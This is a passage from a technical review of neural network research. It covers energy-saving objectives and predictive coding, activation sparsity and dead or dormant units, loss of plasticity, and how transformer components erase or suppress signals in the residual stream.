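Eye movements provide a harder test because the next input depends on where the eye lands. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) applied the same preactivation objective to photographs of natural scenes in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*. Their network received each photograph through a window half its width and height, which moved to seven positions chosen to resemble human eye movements. Before each move, the network was given the move's direction and distance, but never the window's position in the photograph.

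The network learned to send inhibition matched to the part of the scene that would appear next. Its preactivations were lower than if the inhibition had copied the previous view or the average view. They were also lower than when the researchers shuffled the movement signals or trained the network without them. A linear probe could read the window's position from the hidden units, accounting for 91% of the variation in horizontal position and 93% in vertical position. The network had learned to track this position by adding up its movements, so that it could cancel the next view.

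Nortmann and colleagues then silenced the 22 units, out of 4,096, that contributed most to this position signal. This made the network's feedback resemble a negative of the current view instead of the next one. Its preactivations rose until they were no lower than those of a network trained without movement signals, while silencing 22 random units made no notable difference. The position units had been more active than the average hidden unit, even though training penalised them for it. Nortmann and colleagues describe this activity as an investment that saves energy elsewhere. They measured energy by the same preactivation objective used in training and, unlike Ali and colleagues, did not confirm the saving with separate figures for outputs and transmission.

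### When saving energy competes with a task

The digit and eye-movement networks were trained only to reduce their preactivations, so training could not save energy by lowering task performance. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) trained networks both to use less energy and to classify handwritten digits. Each unit had two compartments with separate voltages. One compartment received feedback from the layer above. The other received input from the layer below, was influenced by the feedback compartment, and produced the unit's spikes.

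The energy term was the average absolute difference between the two voltages. It doesn't directly count spikes, because the difference can be zero when both voltages are high. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the spikes and weights separately, and found both were lower than in networks trained without the energy term. But the error rate on new digits rose from 1.83% to 2.41%, or about 58 extra mistakes in 10,000 images, and stronger energy penalties reduced both spikes and accuracy further.

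Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network loses accuracy because it loses some of the details that help it classify unusual digits. Feedback from the output carries information about the class, such as what a 3 generally looks like, while input from below carries the details of one particular 3. Reducing the difference between them pulls the network towards the general version, which would remove some of the details.

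The energy term also enabled the networks to fill in missing parts of an image. When the researchers fixed the output at "3" and covered half of an image of a 3, a decoder trained on the network's spikes recovered the whole digit. It could recover digits even with no image. When the researchers set the output to random values and used the same half-covered image, the decoder sometimes recovered a 0 or an 8. Activity in such a network can therefore reflect predictions carried by feedback as well as what is in the image.

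These predictions excited the units below instead of inhibiting them, and the network had no separate error units. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with Ali and colleagues' networks to differences in task, design and definition of energy. Inhibition best reduces a preactivation driven by a positive input, while matching excitation best reduces a difference between two voltages. How a network learns to handle predictable input therefore depends on how the researcher defines energy.

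In some models, a limit on energy is also a limit on information. A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a set of random variables, and its training penalises the amount of information they carry. *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) considers the case where these variables are spike counts that follow a Poisson distribution. If a unit has a baseline rate r and an input multiplies that rate by g, the penalty is:

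penalty = r × (g log g − g + 1)

The penalty is zero when the rate doesn't change (g = 1). The penalty for signalling by doubling the rate is ten times as large from a baseline of 10 spikes as from a baseline of 1, so training favours low baseline rates. A stronger penalty reduces the number of spikes but also limits how much information they can carry about the input. Whether this makes the network more efficient depends on whether its task requires the lost information.

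### Stimuli that the task does not require

Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues, in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, used a task in which some of the input was unnecessary. Each trial began with one of two colours. Half a second later a square or a diamond appeared, drawn thick or thin, while the colour stayed on. Neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward, which depended on their combination. For example, one colour might earn a reward with a square and the other with a diamond.

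The width of the shape never mattered. Colour mattered only once the shape had appeared, so a network could ignore colour for the first half second without making more errors.

Stroud and colleagues trained networks of 50 units to predict the reward, with a penalty on their squared firing rates. They used five penalty strengths and five levels of random noise in the units, and trained ten networks for each combination. They then tested how well a linear probe could decode colour and width from the firing rates when each was irrelevant.

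| Noise | Activity penalty | Colour, before the shape appears | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy to read | Easy to read |
| High | Low | Easy to read | Hard to read |
| Low | High | Easy to read | Hard to read |
| Medium | Medium | Weak, but above chance | Hard to read |

All four kinds of network predicted the reward well, and performance dropped only when noise and the penalty were both high. Width was not easier to read than early colour in any combination of noise and penalty, so training suppressed the permanently useless stimulus more than the temporarily useless one.

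Noise makes any signal harder to read, so a poor probe result in a noisy network doesn't prove that the network suppressed the signal. Stroud and colleagues therefore also measured how much average firing rates differed between thick and thin shapes. This difference depended mainly on the activity penalty, as their mathematical analysis had predicted.

The analysis uses a simplified linear model with one relevant and one irrelevant stimulus. Let γ be the strength of the response to the relevant stimulus, α the strength of the response to the irrelevant one, β the overlap between the two directions (from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical), and σ the noise. The best possible readout improves with:

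separation = (γ² / 2σ²) × (1 − β²α² / (4σ² + α²))

and the cost of activity is:

cost = constant + γ²/4 + α²/4

The activity penalty therefore applies to both stimuli equally, but the irrelevant one affects accuracy only if the directions overlap. With γ = 2, α = 2 and σ = 0.5, the best readout is correct 97.7% of the time if there is no overlap and 88.2% if the overlap is 0.9. In both cases, removing the irrelevant response halves the part of the penalty that depends on the stimuli, but it improves accuracy only when the directions overlap.

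In the networks with medium noise and a medium penalty, the overlap was small both before and after learning, so the formula implies that suppressing width did little to reduce interference. Suppression mainly reduced activity by discarding information that the task did not use. That is efficient for this task but would be a disadvantage if width became relevant later.

The networks could not discard colour in the same way. To study how they suppressed it, Stroud and colleagues trained networks of only two units, whose full state can be plotted in two dimensions. With medium noise and a medium penalty, both colours pushed the units below the threshold for firing. Suppose a unit receives an input of −1 for one colour and −3 for the other. It is silent in both cases, so a probe on its firing rate cannot distinguish the colours. When the shape adds an input of 2, the totals become 1 and −1,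 and the unit fires only for the first colour.

This information is hidden, like the signal below a threshold in the earlier example. In the 50-unit networks, the share of negative colour inputs rose with noise and with the activity penalty, which suggests the same mechanism. However, the colour stayed on the screen after the shape appeared, so the networks could receive it again when they needed it. The experiment therefore does not show that a silent state can store a colour that is no longer on the screen.

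### Comparison with monkeys

Stroud and colleagues compared their networks with recordings of 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques, made while the animals saw the same stimuli. The recordings began with the first session, so they could compare early and late learning.

Over the sessions, the combination of colour and shape became easier to read from the neurons, while width became harder to read, as did colour before the shape appeared. Firing rates also fell over the sessions, at all stages of the trial but most of all before the shape appeared. By the later sessions, they were no higher while the colour was showing alone than before the colour appeared. Of the networks that Stroud and colleagues compared with the recordings, those with medium noise and a medium penalty changed most like the neurons.

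The animals did not have to respond, so there was no behavioral measure of accuracy. The evidence that they learned the rule comes from the same neurons whose activity fell.

eLife, which published the study, rated its analysis of the networks as valuable but called the evidence that the same mechanisms operate in the prefrontal cortex incomplete. One reviewer noted that the match was highly qualitative, because activity levels, timing and decoding accuracy all differed between the networks and the animals. Another argued that the change in colour signals might have causes other than metabolic cost. A third suggested that the irrelevant information might already be suppressed before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

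Stroud and colleagues replied that their account directly predicts falling firing rates, and that noise and energy use constrain every neural circuit. They accepted that suppression could occur in the inputs to the prefrontal cortex, since their proposed mechanism includes negative inputs. But their own results support the concern about other causes. Changing the strength of the input connections before training had effects similar to those of changing the noise, so a network's resemblance to the monkeys doesn't show which factor was responsible.

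The study also counts only firing rates as energy use. Pushing a unit far below its threshold adds nothing to this measure, even though it requires inhibitory signals. Stroud and colleagues acknowledge that synaptic transmission uses more energy in the brain than any other process. The digit networks trained only on outputs had the same kind of objective, and they used more energy in total. The fall in the monkeys' firing rates therefore shows that activity decreased, but not necessarily that energy use did.

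### Prediction without an energy penalty

Signs of prediction would suggest that a network was efficient if networks predicted only to save energy. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) tested whether prediction can arise for another reason. They converted 700 Bach compositions into chord sequences, added noise, and trained recurrent networks to recover the current chord. The training objective did not include the next chord or a penalty for activity.

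They then froze the networks and trained a linear probe to predict the next chord from the hidden state. At moderate noise, the probe did better than a model that received the current chord without noise. The networks therefore held information about the next chord that the current chord did not provide.

This happened only when the standard deviation of the noise was between about 0.15 and 0.4, for notes coded as 0 or 1. Gupta and Tabas explain the range with a calculation. If each of the 12 possible notes is present half the time, the chance of identifying the whole chord from one noisy observation is Φ(1/(2σ))¹², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Below 0.15, the chance is over 99%, so earlier chords are hardly needed. Above 0.4, it is under 27%, and the observations are too unreliable for the network to learn which chords tend to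 follow which. Between these limits, knowing the earlier chords helps the network identify the current one.

The result shows that useful predictive information can arise without an energy penalty. It is weaker evidence that the networks themselves compute predictions. The comparison model received only the current chord, so a network that stored several earlier chords could outperform it if the probe turned that stored information into a prediction.

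Gupta and Tabas also found that the hidden state changed more when a chord was less predictable, even after they accounted for how many notes had changed. In a brain recording, this would look like an error signal. Small responses to predictable input therefore don't prove that a network has learned to save energy. As with the simulated N400, the measure was the change in activity, not its level. Gupta and Tabas did not test whether the networks that predicted best were also less active.

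Whether prediction saves energy is still debated, according to the survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024). Gupta and Tabas argue that a system has to transmit predictions constantly to compute errors, which cancels most of the gain. In the digit networks, the energy total included the signals sent by prediction units, and it rose when Ali and colleagues silenced those units, so the predictions saved more energy than they used. But the formula does not include the length of connections. Predictions in a brain may have to travel between distant regions, and longer connections take more energy to maintain, so the saving there could be smaller or disappear.

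## Are silent units a saving or a defect?

A unit that outputs zero for one input may respond strongly to the next, or it may never respond to anything. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and any given input activates 50 of them. If different inputs activate different units, the whole layer can be useful. If every input activates the same 50, the other 950 contribute nothing. Activation sparsity is 95% in both cases, whether it is measured on one input or averaged over many. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to count how often each unit responds over a whole dataset.

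Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained two language models of 1.5 billion parameters. In both, a token activated an average of 29 of the 5,632 units in an MLP layer. In one model, over 30% of the units stayed silent through more than a million tokens. In the other, the researchers partly re-randomised the incoming weights of such dead units after every training step, and almost no units stayed silent.

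The dataset also has to be large. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, ran the language model T5-Base on 409,600 tokens and counted how often each unit in its first MLP layer was active. About 93.5% of the units were active on fewer than 10% of the tokens, but every unit was active at least once. The least active unit was active on about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four. In a random sample of 10,000 tokens, that unit would have about a 90% chance of looking dead.

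### Sparsity without a sparsity penalty

T5-Base uses ReLU, and about half its MLP units are active before training, because random weights produce positive and negative sums about equally often. Li and colleagues found that training reduced the average to 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12%, even though nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros. They found similar sparsity in image models, and larger models had a smaller share of active units. Widening the layers lowered the share but raised the number of active units, so a sparser model can have more activity in total.

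Sparsity may arise because the network finds a compact description of its data. If so, it should disappear when the data have no structure to describe. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on random labels and, separately, on images made of random pixels. In both experiments, fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active after training. With an endless supply of random images and labels, which no network could memorise, the share rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, still far below the half that were active before training. These networks had no meaningful relationship between images and labels to learn, so sparsity alone does not show that a network has found an efficient way to do its task.

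Li and colleagues suggest that sparsity comes from the training process instead. Suppose the network's output is the sum of each unit's activation aᵢ multiplied by its vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, and training reduces half the squared distance between this output and a target. At the start, the outgoing weights are random, average zero, and have no relation to one another or to the target. Averaged over those random weights, the gradient of the error for unit i is:

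expected gradient = aᵢ × (average squared length of vᵢ)

At the start of training, the expected gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's activation is positive for every active unit, so gradient descent tends to lower the activation. The unit's outgoing weights are still random, so its contribution adds error on average, and the easiest way to reduce that error is to make the contribution smaller. The argument holds only at the start, because training soon makes the outgoing weights depend on the targets. In T5, the share of active units dropped early in training and then levelled off.

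A later explanation is based on flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect the error. Training with noisy gradients tends to end at such settings. Silent ReLU units help make a minimum flat because small changes to their weights usually don't change the output. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposed this link, and *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) derived a formula that relates sparsity to flatness, the size of the layer's input and its gradients. In both explanations, sparsity is a by-product of training, whether or not it saves anything.

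### Zeros in current models

Some recent models still produce many exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of MLP activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU. This figure hardly varied between batches of text. In a much smaller GPT-style model, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

Most current models use a different design called SwiGLU, according to *Prox* (2026), which names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Each unit multiplies two values computed from the same input:

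unit output = SiLU(gate sum) × second sum

SiLU turns a gate sum of −3 into about −0.14, which is small but not zero. When Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU, all 5,632 units in a layer had nonzero outputs. With ReLU and no penalty on activity, an average of 911 (about 16%) did. The SiLU model scored 47.1% on a set of reasoning tasks and the ReLU model scored 46.4%, so a large difference in exact zeros accompanied only a small difference in performance.

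For models without exact zeros, a more useful measure is the critical sparsity of Szatkowski and colleagues, the largest share of activations that can be set to zero with almost no loss of performance. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) cite the Szatkowski group's figure of at most 40% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity tends to rise with model size but also varies between tasks and kinds of model. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in a whole text over several passes, it averaged 57% or 68%, depending on which activations they set to zero.

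The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B gave longer answers on a general knowledge test when more of its activations were set to zero, and some answers exceeded the length limit. The extra tokens can cancel out the computation saved on each token.

### When a zero saves arithmetic

An ordinary matrix multiplication carries out every multiplication, including those by zero, so it takes the same work whatever the values are. The software or hardware saves work only if it identifies the zeros before multiplying and skips them.

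Consider a small SwiGLU-style layer with a 4-number input, 10 units and a 4-number output. It has three matrices of 40 weights each, one for the gates, one for the second sums and one for the output. Suppose the gate function produces exact zeros and 9 of the 10 gates are zero. The numbers of multiplications are:

| Step | Without skipping | With skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Gate sums | 40 | 40 |
| Second sums | 40 | 4 |
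| Output | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 48 |

The software must compute all the gates to find out which are zero. It can then skip the second sums of the nine silent units and their contributions to the output. If s is the share of zeros, the general formula from Lomeli and colleagues is:

reduction in operations = 3 / (3 − 2s)

At 90% sparsity, the layer needs 2.5 times fewer operations. Even if every gate were zero, the reduction could not exceed a factor of three. Lomeli and colleagues exceeded this limit by reducing the computation needed for the gate matrix, which cut operations by a factor of 5.8 at 89% sparsity.

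To get so many zeros, the researchers took partly trained SiLU models, replaced SiLU with a function that outputs zero for negative sums, and continued training with a penalty on activity. With the standard gate matrix and a target of 90% zeros, a 0.8-billion-parameter model had 0.7% higher prediction error than one trained for the same time without these changes.

Running times fell by less than the number of operations did. In a model with 5.8 billion parameters, 90% sparsity with standard gates made the MLP layers about twice as fast on a GPU and the whole model 1.5 times as fast on a CPU. These gains apply when the model processes one token at a time. In a batch, different tokens need different units, and the software has to load the weights for every unit that any token needs. If each of eight tokens independently activated 10% of the units, the batch would need 57% of them, and the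 reduction in weights loaded would fall from 2.5-fold to about 1.4-fold. The units activated by real tokens overlap more than this, so the loss is usually smaller.

Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU software specifically for sparse activations in batches. For their ReLU model, which had an average of 911 active units per layer, skipping the zeros was slower than computing everything, even though 84% of the values were zero. Tracking the positions of the nonzero values took more time than skipping the zeros saved. With a penalty that reduced the average to 29 active units, the model ran about 18% faster than the original with ordinary software and used 12% less energy per token. Its accuracy was 46.2%, against 46.4% for the original. The practical saving was therefore much smaller than the 31-fold drop in active units.

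More commonly, networks skip work in large blocks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are used for each token. The other experts are silent because the model doesn't run them, which saves arithmetic on ordinary hardware.

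### Networks trained to switch units off

Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Switchable Activation Networks*, made the choice of active units part of training. Their method, SWAN, gives every unit a gate whose value p lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the input. The training objective penalises open gates and can include their computing cost, for example:

objective = task error + λ × expected number of operations

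The factor λ sets how much accuracy can be lost to save an operation. A gate stays open only if its unit reduces the task error by more than the penalty for running it.

During training, the network multiplies each unit's output by p. These soft gates save no computation, because the network still computes every unit. They can also make the network look much sparser than it is, since almost all the gates may be below the cut-off while accuracy stays near perfect. This happens because later normalisation layers often cancel the reduction in scale. When the network is in use, hard gates replace the soft ones. A unit keeps its full output if p is above a threshold such as 0.5, and otherwise switches off. Lower activity can save operations only with hard gates, and only accuracy measured with them shows whether the network can do without the silent units.

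On handwritten digits, the active share fell to about 3% while accuracy stayed near 100%. On two larger image classifiers, Ale and colleagues also compared SWAN with channel pruning, which permanently removes groups of units after training. When pruning left 5% of the operations, accuracy fell to 16% in one classifier and 10% in the other, even after further training. With SWAN, both classifiers kept accuracy above 90% at extreme compression levels after five more passes through the training data. Ale and colleagues caution that irregular patterns of silent units may not make a network run faster on GPUs.

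Their method can also delete units whose gates stay closed on every input, which leaves a smaller network that runs efficiently on ordinary hardware. Units that are always silent are therefore easier to turn into a saving than units that are silent only on some inputs. In Cetin and colleagues' model with over 30% dead units, deleting those units would remove the same share of MLP arithmetic without special software. But the network may still need those units if it has more to learn.

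### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied units that go quiet during reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They gave each unit a score:

score = (unit's average |activation| over many inputs) / (mean of these averages across the layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four units with average activations of 2, 1.5, 0.46 and 0.04. The mean is 1, so dividing by it gives scores equal to the activations, and only the last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1. Halving every activation in the layer leaves the scores unchanged, so the measure does not detect a uniform fall in activity.

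In agents learning to play Atari games, the share of dormant units rose throughout training. These agents learn partly from their own predictions of future reward, so the target values they are trained to match keep changing. Sokar and colleagues tested whether this caused the rise. In image classifiers, dormancy fell over time with fixed labels but rose when the researchers kept reshuffling the labels, jumping at each reshuffle. In agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, dormancy still rose, but it fell when the researchers also fixed the target values. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

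Dormant units mostly stayed dormant. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, its gradient is zero, so training does not change its incoming weights. The unit can recover only if earlier layers change enough to make that sum positive again for some input.

Removing dormant units did not affect the agents' performance. A unit that is always zero carries no information about the input, whereas a unit active on a tenth of inputs can convey up to 0.47 bits through its on/off state alone. A layer with a permanently silent unit may still carry all the information about the current input that the task needs, because other units can supply it. But dormant units reduce the network's plasticity, which is its ability to learn something new.

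Sokar and colleagues took an agent's network that had many dormant units and trained it to imitate a better agent. The network's performance got worse during training, while a newly initialised network given the same training kept improving. The old network also differed from the new one in all its other weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dormancy.

Resetting the dormant units is a more direct test. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, periodically finds dormant units, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If a unit was completely silent, the reset leaves the network's output unchanged but lets training change the unit's weights again. ReDo reduced dormancy and improved game scores. The benefit was especially clear when agents made more training updates per step of play, which caused their performance to collapse without ReDo.

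### Loss of plasticity

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured how well networks could still learn over thousands of tasks. They trained each network to distinguish one pair of classes of ImageNet photographs after another, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The average difficulty stayed the same, so a fall in accuracy on new pairs meant that the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse.

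This is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept training on old classes to rule out forgetting as they added new ones, five at a time, up to 100. They compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to hurt, and with all 100 the older network's accuracy was 5% lower. Over the same period, the number of units active less than 1% of the time rose rapidly.

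That cut-off could also include useful units that respond only to rare inputs. In T5-Base, about 1% of the units in the first MLP layer were active on fewer than 1% of tokens, but all of them responded to some input. A rise in rarely active units is therefore stronger evidence of a problem when the network's ability to learn also falls.

Loss of plasticity can also hurt performance on an unchanging task if the agent has to keep learning. When a simulated ant-like robot was trained to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the floor and the goal stayed the same. Most of the network's units became dormant.

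Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a very small number of the least useful units throughout training. It scores usefulness with a running average of:

|activation| × sum of the absolute outgoing weights

A unit with an activation of 10 and outgoing weights that sum to 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights that sum to 2 scores 1. The less active unit is more useful because it affects later units more. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. The network no longer lost plasticity, and almost no units were dead.

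A penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity, keeping networks learning through at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks without resetting any units. Dormancy is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of plasticity loss. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), described dead units as only a partial explanation. *SingularClip* (2026) lists other mechanisms, including weights that grow so large that each update changes the network too little. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause remains unknown.

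### Is low activity the right sign of a defect?

Recent work has weakened the case for using low activity to diagnose lost plasticity. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) tested ReDo on a newer reinforcement learning network with residual connections and layer normalisation. ReDo had trouble identifying the units that had lost their ability to learn, and resetting the units it chose did not restore the agent's learning. The paper proposes measuring each unit's gradients instead, because gradients determine how much training can change the unit.

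A unit can also be defective while highly active, in which case a measure of low activity would miss it. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tracks dormant units together with "linearized" units, whose sums are positive for every input. With ReLU, such a unit never switches off, so it computes only a linear function of its inputs.

Leaving out many of a network's connections can also help keep its units active. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with all their connections showed rising dormancy and collapsing gradients, while large networks with many connections missing largely avoided both without resets.

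Some units are dormant before training begins. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PPO with methods that change weights by random variation and selection instead of gradients. Over successive tasks, dormancy rose in PPO networks that used ReLU but stayed flat in the evolved networks. An untrained network of the same shape had the same level of dormancy as the evolved networks when given the same inputs. Researchers therefore need to compare a high dormant share with that of an untrained network before attributing it to training.

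Dead units may also do little harm when the task does not change. In Cetin and colleagues' language models, reviving dead units raised accuracy only from 46.2% to 46.6%. Those scores measure how well the models performed at the end of training, not how well they could learn something new.

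## How do language models cancel signals inside themselves?

A unit that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, but an active component can remove a signal that is already there. If an early component adds a vector and a later one adds the negative of that vector, the two cancel, and the later component's output makes the stream's vector shorter.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can erase vectors they have stored. To erase a vector of length 1, an MLP layer reads it after normalisation and adds its negative. Vectors of other lengths need a less direct construction, because normalisation discards the vector's length, which determines how much the layer must subtract.

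A trained model may erase signals because space in its residual stream is limited. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer has far more neurons and attention outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. They speculated that some components manage the stream like a computer's memory, clearing old contents to make room for new ones.

### An early head that later heads erase

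Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for such clearing in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To track how much of a component's output b remained in the stream a, they used the projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Suppose a head writes b = (2, 0) and the residual stream becomes (2, 3). The ratio of the stream's component along b to the length of b is 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later component writes (−1.8, 0), the stream becomes (0.2, 3) and the ratio drops to 0.1. The stream's norm falls from 3.6 to 3.0, even though another component was active. The ratio covers only the direction of b, so it doesn't measure whether other components have already copied the information elsewhere.

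Janiak and colleagues measured the ratio on 300 random samples of the model's training data. The output of one attention head in layer 0, the first layer, stayed almost fully present through layer 1. In layer 2, six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases, they subtracted more than 112% of the original output, leaving a signal in the opposite direction.

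To test whether the opposite directions were a coincidence, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the input that the six heads use to compute what they write, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. The six heads therefore respond to the early head's output and write its negative. The ratio in the modified run still fell in later layers, which suggests that later components can erase the output too.

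This is good evidence of erasure, but only for one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues did not identify which components use the early head's output before layer 2 removes it, or test whether the model uses the cleared direction for something else, so the idea that erasure is meant to make room is still a conjecture. If it is correct, the model gains space in the residual stream but saves no arithmetic, since it has to run the six heads to clear the output of one.

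### Why direct attribution misleads

Erasure causes problems for direct logit attribution, a common method of working out what each component does. A language model ends by multiplying its final state by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to a single component's output and treats the resulting scores as that component's contribution. This assumes that no later component erases the output.

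Suppose an early head raises the logit of "bottom" by 2 relative to "top", and later heads remove 1.8 of that. Direct attribution assigns 2 to the early head and −1.8 to the later heads, so they appear to have large opposing effects on the next word, even though their net effect is only 0.2.

GELU-4L showed a similar pattern. The direct effects of the early head and the erasing heads were correlated at −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. Janiak and colleagues then wrote a prompt about something in a cupboard that ended "either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Direct attribution suggested that the early head made "bottom" more likely relative to "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed. The same replacement greatly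 changed the contributions of four other heads that direct attribution had ranked highly.

The early head therefore wasn't using the prompt to choose between the words. Its output in this direction is nearly the same for any text, so erasing that part of the output loses little information.

### Outputs that a model no longer needs

A component's output may become redundant once another component has used it, even if nothing erases it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small two-layer transformers that sort lists of numbers. Of 40 trained models, 17 needed both attention layers to do the task.

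In these 17 models, the researchers subtracted the first attention layer's output from the stream after the first MLP layer had read that output. The models' predictions stayed the same at 98.5% or more of positions. In a separate test, they subtracted the first MLP layer's output just before the final readout. Predictions stayed the same at 91% or more of positions in 12 models, but at only 2% to 47% in the other five.

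Gatmiry and colleagues call this cleanup, but they removed the outputs themselves, and the trained models leave both in the stream. The experiment shows that much of a stream's activity can be left over from earlier steps and can be removed without harm. But the same removal can destroy information that another model trained on the same task needs, since the five models that failed still relied on the first MLP layer's output at the end.

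The sorting models may leave leftover signals in place because they have less to represent than a model of web text and code, and so need less space. Neither study tested whether a shortage of space causes models to erase signals.

### Signs of erasure in larger models

Studies of larger models have mostly used broader measures. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) computed the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it adds to. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They interpret a positive value as strengthening existing features, a value near zero as writing new ones, and a negative value as erasing features.

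When Llama 3.1 70B was given ten school mathematics problems, similarity was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network and turned positive around the middle. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Similarity nearly always changed from negative to positive between 56% and 75% of the way through the network, whatever its size.

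A negative similarity doesn't mean that the stream gets shorter. If a layer adds a vector u to the stream h, the new squared length is:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h · u) + ‖u‖²

Adding an update u to the residual stream h shrinks the stream only if their cosine similarity is below −‖u‖ / (2‖h‖). For example, the update (−1, 3) and the stream (4, 0) have a similarity of −0.32, but adding them lengthens the stream from 4 to 4.24. The update removes 1 unit of the old signal and adds 3 units in a new direction.

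The measure also compares a layer's output with the whole residual stream, so it can't show which component's output the layer is erasing. Csordás and colleagues add that features in superposition overlap, which makes the interpretation less certain, and that the measure doesn't detect new features written at the same time. The results are consistent with widespread erasure in large models, but they are weaker evidence than results from blocking a particular connection.

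Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used model weights to compare the directions that each MLP neuron reads with the direction it writes. A "depletion" neuron detects a direction and writes roughly its opposite. In all 12 models studied, including several Llama and Qwen models, neurons in the early-middle layers tended to add to what they detected, while neurons in the last layers tended to subtract from it. Csordás and colleagues found nearly the reverse order.

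The two results can both be correct, because where a model erases most depends on the measure. The similarity between a layer and the stream includes attention and depends more on strongly active neurons. The comparison of weights counts every neuron equally, including those that rarely activate.

Gerstner and Schütze had trouble interpreting individual depletion neurons. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B sometimes reduces the model's tendency to predict "again". In other texts, it reduces a signal against "again" that has no obvious connection with the text. They suggest this signal arises because unrelated features overlap with the direction for "again", so the neuron would be correcting interference. When "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron can also strengthen that prediction. They had not yet tested their explanations by removing neurons.

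### Copy suppression

Some cancellation is aimed at a particular answer. Given the text "All's fair in love and", parts of GPT-2 Small predict "love", because words that have already appeared in a text are likely to appear again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe an attention head in the second-to-last of the model's 12 layers that works against this prediction. It works in three steps:

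1. Earlier components predict a token that is already in the text.
2. The prediction makes the head attend to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head writes against the token's direction in the stream, which lowers its logit.

If "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" has 4.5, "love" is the more likely of the two at 62%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 makes "war" the more likely at 62%. The head changes the prediction without deleting the information about the earlier word "love", which the model can still access. If researchers disable the components that predict the copy, the head reduces the logit less because it has less to suppress.

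McDougall and colleagues found the mechanism in the head's weights. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They kept only the part of its output that makes the tokens it attends to less likely, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as replacing the head's whole direct effect did, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of that effect.

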